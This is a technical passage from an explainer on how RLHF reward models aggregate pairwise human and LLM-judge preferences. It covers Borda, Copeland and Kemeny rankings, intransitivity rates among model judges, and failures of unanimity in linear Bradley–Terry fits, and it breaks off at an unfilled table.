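One can also see where the scores part ways by treating each of them as a summary of a table. Let Y(y, y') be any measure of how strongly judges favour y over y', with Y(y', y) = −Y(y, y'). We want scores s whose differences match the table as closely as possible, so we minimize the sum over pairs of

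(Y(y, y') − (s(y) − s(y')))².

If every pair counts equally, setting the derivative for s(y) to zero gives

Σ over y' of [Y(y, y') − s(y) + s(y')] = 0.

Only differences matter, so let the scores sum to zero. With n responses, the equation becomes

s(y) = (1/n) · Σ over y' of Y(y, y').

The best score is just the mean of the response's row, including the zero for its comparison with itself. This is the simplest case of HodgeRank, the method that Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. (The statistician Frederick Mosteller had found the same solution for Thurstone's scale in 1951.)

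Three choices of Y recover the three scores:

- With Y = log(P/(1 − P)), the row mean is the mean log-odds score.
- With Y = P − 1/2, it is the mean win probability minus 1/2.
- With Y equal to 1 for a majority win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, it is twice the Copeland score minus 1.

The part of the table that the scores fail to fit is the residual, R(y, y') = Y(y, y') − s(y) + s(y'). Substituting the row means gives

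R(y, y') = (1/n) · Σ over z of [Y(y, y') + Y(y', z) + Y(z, y)].

Each bracket is the sum around a triangle, so the residual consists entirely of loops. Because each of its rows sums to zero, the residual contributes nothing to any response's score.

A score can reverse a majority preference only if the residual for that pair is larger than the pair's margin. In the two-group example, A's log-odds against B are 0.14, but the sum around the loop is 1.58 and the residual is a third of that, 0.53. The fitted gap is therefore 0.14 − 0.53, or −0.38 when computed from unrounded values, so B scores higher.

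A large residual doesn't necessarily mean that the majority preferences form a cycle. The same judgments, generated by Bradley–Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0, give a loop sum of zero in the log-odds table, where they are perfectly consistent, but 0.08 in the win-probability table and 1 in the majority table. In a majority table without ties, the loop sum is 1 or −1 unless the preferences form a cycle, in which case it is 3 or −3. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the residual to judge how far to trust the ranking. If most of the residual comes from triangles, the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items may be meaningless even though the 4th is clearly better than the 60th.

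### Missing comparisons

Row means are the best fit only when every response has been compared with the same opponents equally often. Suppose A, B, C and D have Bradley–Terry rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and judges compare only A with B, A with D, and C with D. B wins 27% of its judgments because its only opponent is the best response, while C wins 73% because its only opponent is the worst. All three scores would rank C above B, although judges would prefer B to C 88% of the time if they compared the two.

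The least-squares fit over the observed pairs corrects for this. With equal weights, the condition for each response becomes

s(y) = the average, over the opponents y has faced, of s(y') + Y(y, y').

A response's score rises with the strength of its opponents as well as with its margins against them. If we use log-odds and set D's score to 0, the equations give A a score of 4, B 3 and C 1, which are the true rewards. When some pairs are missing, the residual can also contain longer loops that can't be found by checking triangles. If the responses fall into two sets and no response in one is compared with any in the other, the data can't determine how the two sets' scores relate.

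This correction assumes that the observed preference probabilities are accurate. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) shows how the selection of pairs can bias them. In its example, people rank three items, and the dataset keeps only the comparison between each person's top two. The worst item is then included only when someone ranked it unusually high. People prefer it to the middle item 17% of the time, but it wins 44% of the recorded comparisons between the two. The order of the three items stays the same in this case, but the gaps between them shrink.

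### How often the condition fails

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give theoretical reasons to expect cycles. Without ties, they proved, some reward function agrees with every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle, and any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. For three responses, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce one. When at least three labelers rank n responses independently at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

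1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It therefore approaches 1 quickly as the number of responses grows.

The proof covers labelers who are equally likely to give any ranking. It also covers a model in which each response has a weight within fixed bounds. Labelers then pick their favourite with probability proportional to its weight, pick their next favourite from the rest in the same way, and so on.

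Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues note that the pairwise probabilities in the weighted model follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so the population as a whole satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. The cycles come from asking a limited number of labelers about many similar responses, not from cyclic preferences in the population. For a fixed set of responses with unequal weights, the cycles would disappear as the number of labelers grew. The result still matters for preference datasets, which often have only a few judgments per pair.

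One cycle among hundreds of responses may also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all. However, they also proved that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as responses multiply, with a probability that falls roughly as 1/√n for three labelers. (A maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other beats on average, exists even then.)

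When every pair of responses has a verdict, cycles of three can be counted from the number of wins each response has. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) use the classical formula for this in *Can LLMs Rank?*. Every triple without a cycle has exactly one response that beats the other two, so if response i has s_i wins, there are Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2 such triples, and the rest are cycles. With random verdicts, a quarter of all triples would be cyclic on average.

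Most model judges do much better than that:

| Study | Judge | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models judging the coherence of summaries | 0.8–4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |

The figures from *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) cover long answers to questions. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested older judges on replies to instructions. Their weaker judge was close to random, and position bias affected more than 96% of the instructions it judged.

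Averages can hide a few very bad prompts. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge and the quality it was judging, between a third and two thirds of documents had at least one cycle. For coherence, 30.4% of the worst document's triples were cyclic, more than random verdicts would give on average.

Much of the intransitivity in pairwise judgments comes from close pairs. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found the most cycles when all three models had similar quality. Brocai and Becker cite work that attributes 85–90% of transitivity violations to ties.

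Counting cycles is a poor test of the condition, though, because noise alone can create cycles. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for three responses, would produce a cycle 12.7% of the time if asked once about each pair, which is higher than most of the rates in the table. The condition can also fail without any cycles, as it does for A, B, C and D.

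Pokharel and colleagues had three small models prioritize cases for housing or emergency care, and report that the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew. In a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced rewards, that share would fall as 1/n², where n is the number of cases. But the researchers drew each set of cases at random from a fixed pool, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of cyclic triples as the whole pool, whatever process produced the verdicts. The constant share therefore isn't evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

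A better test uses the preference probabilities directly. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, ran this test on JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 98.4% of 11,841 ordered triples, but strong stochastic transitivity held in only 80.2%. They also found 639 cycles among 82,160 triples, or 0.8%. So a judge can have almost no cycles and still violate strong stochastic transitivity, the condition for agreement, in about a fifth of cases. Some of these violations may be trivial, since JEV rounds its probabilities to two decimal places and even a shortfall of 0.01 counts. The results also describe one model's own probabilities, which could differ from the shares found by asking many people.

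Xu and colleagues ran another test, ranking 20 language models by their win rates against each of the 20 in turn. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the models should keep the same order whichever opponent they all face, apart from ties, but only 20% of them kept the same position throughout. The averaged win rates contained no cycles, but they did contain smaller inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o but won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won 68%. Sampling error could explain some of the changes in rank among closely matched models.

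There is less evidence about cycles among people. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard that found a cycle in the preferences of a large electorate. Dong and colleagues' results on jokes and sushi show that one reward per item cannot fit pooled human preferences exactly, but the fit can be poor even without a cycle.

Even when the condition fails, the scores may lead to similar rankings. Gupta and Kumar ranked their eight summarization systems for coherence using win rate, a Bradley–Terry fit and Copeland score. For each of the four judges, all three rankings had the same correlation with the human ranking.

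## What a Bradley–Terry reward model computes

Researchers describe standard preference training in two ways that seem incompatible. Azar and colleagues treat reward modelling and DPO as the case of their objective where Ψ is the logit, so training maximizes mean log-odds. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by Borda score. In the four-response table above, D has the highest mean log-odds but B has the highest Borda score, so the two descriptions predict different winners.

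The two descriptions conflict only when the Bradley–Terry model is false. Azar and colleagues' proof assumes that the judgments follow the model, in which case every score gives the same ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof doesn't assume this, so the Borda description is correct for judgments like those in the table.

### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda score

Suppose that both responses in every pair come independently from μ, and that each response can have any reward at all. For a single pair with reward gap g, the derivative of the average loss was σ(g) − P. When a response y meets many opponents z, the derivative of the whole loss with respect to r(y) is an average of such terms, multiplied by how often y appears:

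μ(y) · E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At the minimum, this derivative is zero for every response. Since the average of P(y ≻ z) over opponents is the Borda score,

Borda(y) = E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The left side is the share of judgments that y wins, and the right side is the share that the fitted model predicts. The two must match on average for each response, but they can differ against any particular opponent.

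Let f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))] be the predicted win share of a response with reward t. Every response faces the same opponents, so the same f applies to all of them, and Borda(y) = f(r(y)). The logistic function is strictly increasing, so f is too. One response therefore has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Fitting the four-response table, with all pairs counted equally, gives these predicted win rates and rewards:

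| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Mean win probability | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 41.7% | 78.8% | 44.5% | 0.550 | 0.19 |
| B | 58.3% | – | 83.9% | 52.8% | 0.650 | 0.52 |
| C | 21.2% | 16.1% | – | 17.7% | 0.184 | −1.12 |
| D | 55.5% | 47.2% | 82.3% | – | 0.616 | 0.41 |

The model's table has the same means as the judges' table, but the individual entries are quite different. Judges prefer D to C in 99.9% of judgments, but the model predicts 82.3%. Judges prefer A to B and to D by small majorities, but the model predicts that A loses to both. The model ranks B first, D second and A, the Condorcet winner, third.

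D's near-total victory over C matters much less to a Bradley–Terry fit than to mean log-odds, because the two methods measure errors on different scales. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the Bradley–Terry loss is a constant plus the average KL divergence between the judges' split on each pair and the model's split, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If a model gave C and D equal rewards, the divergence on that pair would be only 0.69. In the least-squares fit that produces the mean log-odds score, the same error would be 6.91², or about 48.

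The loss also depends on the judgments only through the Borda scores. For one pair, the average loss simplifies to

log(1 + e^g) − P · g.

Averaged over all pairs, the part that contains P is E[r(y) · (2·Borda(y) − 1)]. Two tables with the same Borda scores therefore give the same rewards, even if their individual entries differ. The same expression appeared in the derivation of IPO, with a(y) in place of r(y), so DPO and IPO use the same information from the judgments. They differ in how they penalize a large gap, since DPO uses log(1 + e^g) and IPO uses a square.

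If the one person in the earlier group of 1,000 who prefers C to D switched, making the preference for D unanimous, D's mean log-odds would become infinite, but the fitted gap between D and C would grow by only 0.003. Fitted rewards become infinite only if the responses split into two sets and every response in one set always beats every response in the other. Small datasets are often this one-sided, so Azar and colleagues' concern about infinite rewards still applies to them.

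### From tournaments to language models

Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on rating players from tournament results. In a tournament, the identity means that each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. If every pair of players has met equally often, the fitted strengths must rank the players by their number of wins. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the identity in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. According to the survey, all of them assumed that the win probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model.

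Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues made the link with Borda voting explicit in 2009, in nearly the form given here. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to language models, and cite similar work by Rajkumar and Agarwal from 2014. Their interest was in what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. It might be who the annotator was, or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful response or the more harmless one. The theorem takes the preference probabilities as given, so it holds whatever mixture of people and instructions produced them. (Whether Borda is a better way to combine people's preferences than averaging their utilities is a separate question.)

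They state the theorem for pairs chosen uniformly at random, and add a small penalty on squared rewards so that a finite solution always exists. The penalty does not change the ranking, because it adds a multiple of r(y) to the right-hand side of the identity, which still increases with r(y). Halpern and colleagues' version has no penalty and holds for any opponent distribution, but it assumes that a finite solution exists.

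### When the log-odds description is also right

If the judgments follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted rewards equal the mean log-odds up to a constant, so the two descriptions give the same policy as well as the same ranking.

Developers can build a dataset for which the Bradley–Terry model is true. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the model holds if and only if, for each prompt, the winning response comes from one distribution and the losing response independently from another. Developers can meet this condition by having a strong model write all the "chosen" responses and a weak model all the "rejected" ones. The reward is then log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the strong and the weak model would write y. This reward model is well specified, but it has learned which model probably wrote a response, from data in which no judge compared responses.

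The descriptions also nearly agree when every preference is close to even. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry fit is then approximately a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons. If all pairs count equally, that fit gives the mean log-odds score. The descriptions nearly agree because log(P/(1 − P)) is approximately 4(P − 1/2) when P is near one half. At P = 0.6, the log-odds are 0.41 and the linear approximation gives 0.40. The scores can differ greatly only when some preferences are lopsided, where the approximation is poor. At P = 0.9 the two values are 2.20 and 1.60, and at P = 0.999 they are 6.91 and 2.00.

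### A stretched Borda score

The fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score, but its value is the inverse of f applied to that score. The slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, so the slope of f is too. A gap between two Borda scores therefore becomes a gap in reward at least four times as large (counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win). The gap grows by a larger factor near the ends of the scale, where f is flatter.

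With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the policies for the four-response table are these:

| Response | Bradley–Terry reward | Mean win probability | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.5% | 25.9% | 10.5% |
| B | 35.7% | 28.6% | 19.1% |
| C | 6.9% | 17.9% | 0.4% |
| D | 31.9% | 27.6% | 70.0% |

For this prompt alone, lowering τ to 0.28 would bring the mean-win-probability policy within half a percentage point of the Bradley–Terry policy for every response. But training uses one τ for all prompts, and the stretch varies between prompts. For example, if each prompt has two responses, and τ is 1 for the Bradley–Terry reward and 0.216 for IPO, both policies give the better response 80% of the time when 80% of judgments favour it. When 99% favour it, the Bradley–Terry policy gives it 99% of the time and the IPO policy 91%. So the choice of method affects how strongly the model favours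 clear winners, even though both methods always rank the same response first.

All of this also applies to DPO. Azar and colleagues proved that DPO has the same optimal policy as reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning, whether or not the judgments follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as a finite best reward exists. Policies and rewards correspond one to one, and the DPO loss of a policy equals the reward-modelling loss of its matching reward. With full information about the four-response table, DPO would also favour B.

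### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the true preference probability for every pair. With a finite dataset, the same identity holds for the observed win shares, including any errors in them.

It also needs opponents that come independently from one distribution. If some responses face stronger opponents than others, f differs between responses, and a higher win share need not mean a higher reward. In the earlier example with missing comparisons, C had a higher win share than B only because it faced a weaker opponent. Those judgments followed the Bradley–Terry model, so a Bradley–Terry fit would correctly put B above C. Even when all responses face the same opponents, the ranking depends on which opponents they are, and adding near-duplicates of one response can change it.

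The remaining assumption is that each response can have any reward, independently of the others. Real reward models compute all rewards from one set of parameters, which lets them score new responses. Changing one response's reward therefore changes others, and this can break even a guarantee that seems secure.

### How a reward model can overrule everyone

If every judge has a consistent ranking and prefers response y to response y', a Bradley–Terry fit in which each response's reward can vary freely will always give y the higher reward. Any judge who prefers y' to some third response also prefers y to it. So y does at least as well as y' against every other response and beats y' head to head, which gives y the higher Borda score.

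Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this guarantee fails for linear reward models. In a linear model, each response has a fixed list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, with only the weights learned. This corresponds to training only the final layer of a language model, though developers often train the other layers too. For any such model and any loss from a broad class that includes the Bradley–Terry loss, there is some set of responses and judges for which every judge prefers one response to another but the fitted reward favours the other. More judgments would not help, because the proof assumes that the model is already fitted to every judge's complete ranking.

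A small example shows how this happens. Suppose four responses have these features:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| W | 50 | 70 |
| X | 51 | 75 |
| Y | 52 | 50 |
| Z | 90 | 45 |

Judges prefer the more helpful response in 80% of judgments and the safer one in the other 20%. X is both more helpful and safer than W, so judges always prefer X to W. In every other pair, one response is more helpful and the other is safer, so the more helpful one wins 80% of the time.

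The best linear fit gives each point of helpfulness a weight of 0.021 and each point of safety a weight of −0.033. Relative to W, the rewards are −0.15 for X, 0.71 for Y and 1.66 for Z. The model predicts that X would win 46% of judgments against W, but it wins all of them. With free rewards, the order would be Z, Y, X, W.

The negative weight on safety comes from Y. Judges prefer Y to W in 80% of judgments because Y is two points more helpful, and they prefer Z to Y equally often because Z is 38 points more helpful. The verdicts record only the winner, not the margin. A helpfulness weight that suits the 38-point difference is far too small to explain an 80% share from a two-point difference. But Y is also 20 points less safe than W, so a negative weight on safety makes up most of the shortfall. The same weight then lowers X's reward for its five extra points of safety. A reward based on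 helpfulness alone is in the linear class and would agree with the majority on every pair, including X and W, but it has a higher loss than the fitted reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the model's weights. The limit arises because the loss penalizes a large reward gap in either direction when judges disagree about a pair. Within that limit, comparisons that are frequent, or between responses with very different features, have the most influence on the weights, while a unanimous preference between two similar responses has little. They show that the failure can occur with only one judge if the weights have a fixed total length. In their example, the judge compares three responses, and two of the pairs differ greatly in the first feature. The fit puts nearly all the weight on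 that feature and gets the third pair wrong.

Large groups of annotators rarely agree perfectly, so this may matter little for them. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it matters more when the "judges" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a model compares responses under each in turn. The example above fits that case, with 80% of the comparisons using one principle and 20% the other.

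### Richer reward models

More flexible reward models solve the example above but not the general problem. A quadratic function of the two features could assign any rewards to the four responses, so it would rank them by Borda score. But Hollender and Kraiczy proved that for polynomials of any fixed degree, unanimity fails again on some larger set of responses. For degree d they use d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is four for a linear model and 112 for degree 10.

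Their proof uses two groups of judges, each of which cares about one feature, and places the responses so that a single polynomial fits best and decreases in both features. They then add a near-copy of one response, slightly improved in both features. Every judge prefers the copy, but the fitted reward ranks it lower. A similar construction works for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the size of the parameters is suitably limited. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and transformers. These existence proofs rely on carefully placed responses and don't show how often trained reward models contradict unanimous preferences.

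Changing the data can help a linear reward respect unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that it does so if the differences between compared responses have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two judges differ. Covering all directions evenly is not enough on its own. In the example with W, X, Y and Z, rescaling every difference to the same length is enough to put X above W, although the weight on safety stays slightly negative. Real datasets won't cover all directions evenly, but developers can rescale differences without collecting new judgments.

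Another option is to replace the loss. Ge and colleagues propose leximax Copeland, a rule based on the Copeland score, and add unanimity as a constraint. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) constructs rewards by linear programming. These rewards preserve every unanimous preference, and they agree with all the majority preferences when those contain no cycle.

A richer model can also encounter the cycles described earlier. Dong and colleagues call the loss from confusing different responses the embedding loss, and the loss from preferences that no single reward could fit the agreement cost. In their three-response cycle, where each response beats the next two thirds of the time, a representation that separates all three has no embedding loss. Its best fit gives them equal rewards, with an agreement cost of 0.057 per pair. If the representation merges two of the responses,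 every merged preference becomes 50%, so the agreement cost disappears, but the embedding loss rises to 0.057 and the total stays the same.

The trade-off between the two losses can't by itself explain why an intermediate level of detail often did best in Dong and colleagues' experiments. If a finer representation keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, any reward available on the coarser one is also available on the finer one, so adding detail cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. A worse result with more detail must have another cause, such as limited data, restrictions on the reward function or the training procedure. Dong and colleagues show that the training procedure can be a cause, because learning the representation and the reward together is not guaranteed to find the best level of detail.

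## Majority labels and Copeland-style training

A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score only if it uses every judgment, but developers who collect several judgments per pair often keep just the majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do this on purpose, treating the minority votes as noise. A reward model fitted to these majority labels ranks responses by Copeland score, even though the loss is the same.

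*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which majority labels change the ranking. Two of five people rank red above green above blue, and the other three rank blue above red above green. If every judgment counts, red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first although three of the five people like blue best. With majority labels, blue beats both other colours and comes first.

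### Fitting rewards to majority labels

Suppose each pair has one majority label and there are no ties. Add a penalty of (λ/2) · Σ r(y)² to the Bradley–Terry loss, with a small positive λ, so that a finite best fit always exists. Setting the derivative for r(y) to zero gives

wins(y) = Σ over z ≠ y of σ(r(y) − r(z)) + λ · r(y),

where wins(y) is the number of responses that y beats by majority. This is the identity behind the Borda theorem, with majority labels in place of preference probabilities. By the same argument, a response with more majority wins has a higher reward, and responses with equally many wins have equal rewards.

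The table applies this to the four responses from earlier, where A narrowly beats each of the others and D almost always beats C. The policies shown are for a uniform reference policy and τ = 1.

| Response | Majority wins | Reward from all judgments | Reward from majority labels, λ = 0.1 | Reward from majority labels, λ = 0.01 | Policy's share, λ = 0.1 | Policy's share, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
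| A | 3 | 0.19 | 2.29 | 4.54 | 78.9% | 95.5% |
| B | 2 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 16.3% | 4.3% |
| D | 1 | 0.41 | −0.71 | −1.43 | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| C | 0 | −1.12 | −2.29 | −4.54 | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Majority labels move A from third place to first. They also make the rewards depend heavily on λ, and the rewards grow without limit as λ approaches zero. This happens because the majorities are transitive (A over B over D over C), so any rewards in that order agree with every label, and doubling them always lowers the loss.

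A Condorcet winner is enough to cause this, even if the other responses form a cycle, because raising the winner's reward always lowers the loss.

In a real reward model, early stopping or weight regularization takes the place of λ. Whether the policy gives A 79% or 96% of the time then depends on a training setting and has little to do with A winning 55% of the judgments. IPO avoids this problem because its squared loss reaches its minimum at a finite point for any labels. When trained on majority labels, IPO has the same optimal policy as the general formula with Ψ as the step function.

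### What majority labels keep and what they lose

A Condorcet winner wins all its comparisons, so it always comes first. If the majorities contain no cycle, the whole ranking agrees with them, a property social choice theorists call pairwise majority consistency. The ranking also respects unanimity under the same conditions as the Borda ranking, and for the same reason.

The drawback is that a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same label. In the four-response table, D's win over C could shrink from 99.9% to 50.1% without changing any reward. Likewise, if two prompts have two responses each, and the judges split 3–2 on one and 5–0 on the other, the fit gives both pairs the same gap in reward.

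Ties in the number of wins are also common. With n responses and no tied pairs, each response has between 0 and n − 1 wins, and the win counts all differ only if the majorities are transitive. Any cycle therefore means at least two responses tie. If a coin flip decided the majority for each pair among four responses, at least two responses would tie 62.5% of the time, and there would be a tie for first place half the time.

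Labels near an even split are also fragile, since one judge can reverse a 3–2 majority. Suppose each judge repeats a verdict 68% of the time, as in the three-day retest described earlier, and otherwise switches. After a 3–2 vote, a second round with the same five people would then produce the same majority label only 57% of the time.

### When each pair has one judge

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why standard preference training works well when it can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. They answer that most datasets have only one judgment per pair. Every recorded preference share is then 0 or 1, so each pair's only label is also its majority label, and standard training already uses majority labels. They prove that, under this assumption, the reward model ranks any Condorcet winner first and follows the majority order whenever one exists.

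For datasets with several judgments per pair, they propose replacing the usual loss with

−Σ log σ(r(y) − r(y')), summed over pairs in which a majority prefers y to y'.

This is the fit described above without the penalty. Their proof that it ranks by Copeland score sets the derivatives to zero, which assumes that a finite best fit exists. No finite best fit exists when there is a Condorcet winner, which is the most important case. The conclusion still holds with a small change, which is either to add the penalty or, as Ge and colleagues do, to accept any ranking whose rewards can bring the loss arbitrarily close to its lower limit.

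A more serious problem is that a single person decides each recorded comparison, so the "majority" label may not match what most people prefer. The theorem's Condorcet winner is a response that won all its recorded comparisons. If a different randomly chosen judge decided each pair in the four-response table, A would win all three of its comparisons only 16.6% of the time, D 18.0% and B 24.3%. B is therefore the response most likely to look like a Condorcet winner, although a majority of people prefer A to it.

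This happens because a response's expected number of wins is the sum of its preference probabilities. When a response is compared with many opponents, with a random judge for each comparison, its share of wins approaches its Borda score in the population. A reward model trained on such data follows the Copeland ranking of the labels, but that ranking is a noisy estimate of the population's Borda ranking. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect ordinary training to follow the majorities in the wider population.

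Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement with majorities is largely an incidental result of labelling budgets. They say the main limitation of their modified loss is that it needs many more labels. On current public datasets, training with it is identical to ordinary training.

In the same paper, they also argue that if three of five people prefer a response, a model should ideally give it 60% of the time. Training on majority labels can't achieve this in general, because a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split produce the same label.

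### Majorities and linear rewards

The results so far assume that each response can have any reward. Ge and colleagues also studied majority labels for linear reward models. They proved that if some linear reward agrees with every majority preference, a model fit to the majority labels will rank the responses in the order the majorities prefer. This solves the problem in the earlier example with responses W, X, Y and Z. The majorities there follow helpfulness, so the fit now puts X above W, as every judge does.

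Ge and colleagues proved, however, that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority will sometimes contradict a preference that all judges share. When no linear reward agrees with all the majorities, the rule has to reverse at least one of them. It may reverse a unanimous one, because majority labels don't record which preferences are unanimous.

Their alternative is leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, or LCPO (Pareto optimality is another name for respecting unanimity). It fills the ranking from the top:

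1. For the first position, consider the responses in order of Copeland score.
2. For each one, check whether some set of feature weights ranks it first while respecting every unanimous preference. Choose the first response that passes.
3. Do the same for each later position, keeping the earlier choices fixed.

Each check is a linear program, and m responses require at most about m² checks. The result respects unanimity and follows the majority order whenever a linear reward can produce that order. If more than half of the judges rank the same response first, LCPO also ranks it first. LCPO is also monotone at the top, meaning that a response in first place stays there if a judge moves it higher. The method requires only the direction of each majority and the unanimous preferences, so developers could estimate its inputs from samples without asking anyone for a complete ranking.

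In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) compared LCPO with a linear Bradley–Terry fit in a simulation. The simulation used the six responses from Ge and colleagues' proof that Bradley–Terry fails, with judges split 60/40 between the proof's two groups. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, the Bradley–Terry fit contradicted both the unanimous preference and the majority order in all 30 runs. LCPO never contradicted the unanimous preference, which it enforces directly, and with 100 or more comparisons per pair it followed the majority order in every run.

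The example was built to make Bradley–Terry fail, so the 100% failure rate doesn't show how often Bradley–Terry fails elsewhere. The errors were also low in the ranking. Both methods most often put the same response first, and that response was bad for the minority group. A policy trained with a weak KL penalty would mostly give that response under either method.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* provides better evidence on frequency. It used a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four model-written statements on a topic, and fitted linear rewards with 768 text features to 500 topics at a time. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. A linear program designed to reduce such reversals lowered these rates to 0.4% and 1.7%. These errors are on the preferences used for fitting, so they don't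 show how either reward would rank new statements.

The linear program also works without LCPO's assumption that each judge's own ranking comes from some linear reward. When that assumption fails, LCPO may be unable to fill even the first position. The linear program lets each response's reward deviate slightly from the linear formula during fitting, and it drops some majority preferences if they form a cycle. Only the linear part is useful for new responses, so some reversals remain.

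Changing which responses judges compare is not a substitute for changing the labels. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that an ordinary linear fit can contradict the majority order even on the evenly spread comparisons that restore unanimity.

### A "soft Copeland" loss

Computing a majority label takes several judgments of the same pair. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, instead propose losses that take one verdict at a time and aim to reproduce particular voting rules. For their soft Copeland loss, let Δ be the gap in reward between two responses, and let v be 1 if the first response won and −1 if it lost. The loss is

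−v · s(Δ) + (λ/2) · Δ², where s(Δ) = tanh[β(σ(Δ/t) − 1/2)].

The function s is an S-shaped curve that passes through zero and levels off at ±tanh(β/2). The temperature t and the constant β control how steep it is. The levelling off is meant to imitate the Copeland score, because once one response is clearly ahead, widening the gap barely changes s.

For a single pair, the average loss is

−(2P − 1) · s(Δ) + (λ/2) · Δ².

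An and colleagues proved that the best gap always favours the majority's choice, is zero when P = 1/2, and, if there is a majority, grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The result is correct, but it isn't specific to Copeland. They also proved that the ordinary logistic loss, which ranks by Borda score when there are more than two responses, favours the majority's choice on a single pair.

A second theorem can't show which ranking the loss selects, though it seems to make the connection to Copeland. As the curve becomes a step, the average of s over a response's opponents becomes the response's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of opponents. But a response "wins" here when its fitted reward is higher than its opponent's, whatever the judges prefer. The theorem therefore holds for any rewards without ties, including ones that reverse every majority.

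### The soft Copeland loss leads to Kemeny's rule

To find the ranking that the loss selects, add up the average loss over all pairs and look at the two extremes of λ.

If λ is large, all the gaps are small, and s(Δ) is close to βΔ/(4t). Up to a constant, each pair's loss is then proportional to the squared difference between Δ and a fixed multiple of 2P − 1. This is the least-squares problem from the section on when the scores agree, and its solution ranks responses by mean win probability.

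If λ is small, the rewards can spread out until s(Δ) is close to tanh(β/2) for the higher-ranked response in each pair. Apart from the small penalty, the total loss is then −tanh(β/2) times

Σ over pairs of (2P(y ≻ y') − 1), where y is the higher-ranked response.

Maximizing this sum means finding the ranking that agrees with the most judgments. This is Kemeny's rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959. Copeland's rule uses only the sign of 2P − 1, but its size matters here because each judgment contributes to the loss separately, and pairs are not first reduced to majority labels.

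An and colleagues also propose a "soft Kemeny" loss, σ(−vΔ/t), which equals 1/2 − v · (σ(Δ/t) − 1/2). The soft Copeland loss applies tanh to β times the same bracketed term and adds the penalty. When β is small, tanh is almost a straight line, so the two losses differ only by a scale factor, a constant and the penalty. A larger β makes the curve steeper, much as a lower temperature t does in the soft Kemeny loss.

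Kemeny and Copeland can disagree completely about which response is best. Take five responses with these preference probabilities:

| Response | Against F | Against G | Against H | Against J | Against K | Copeland | Mean win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
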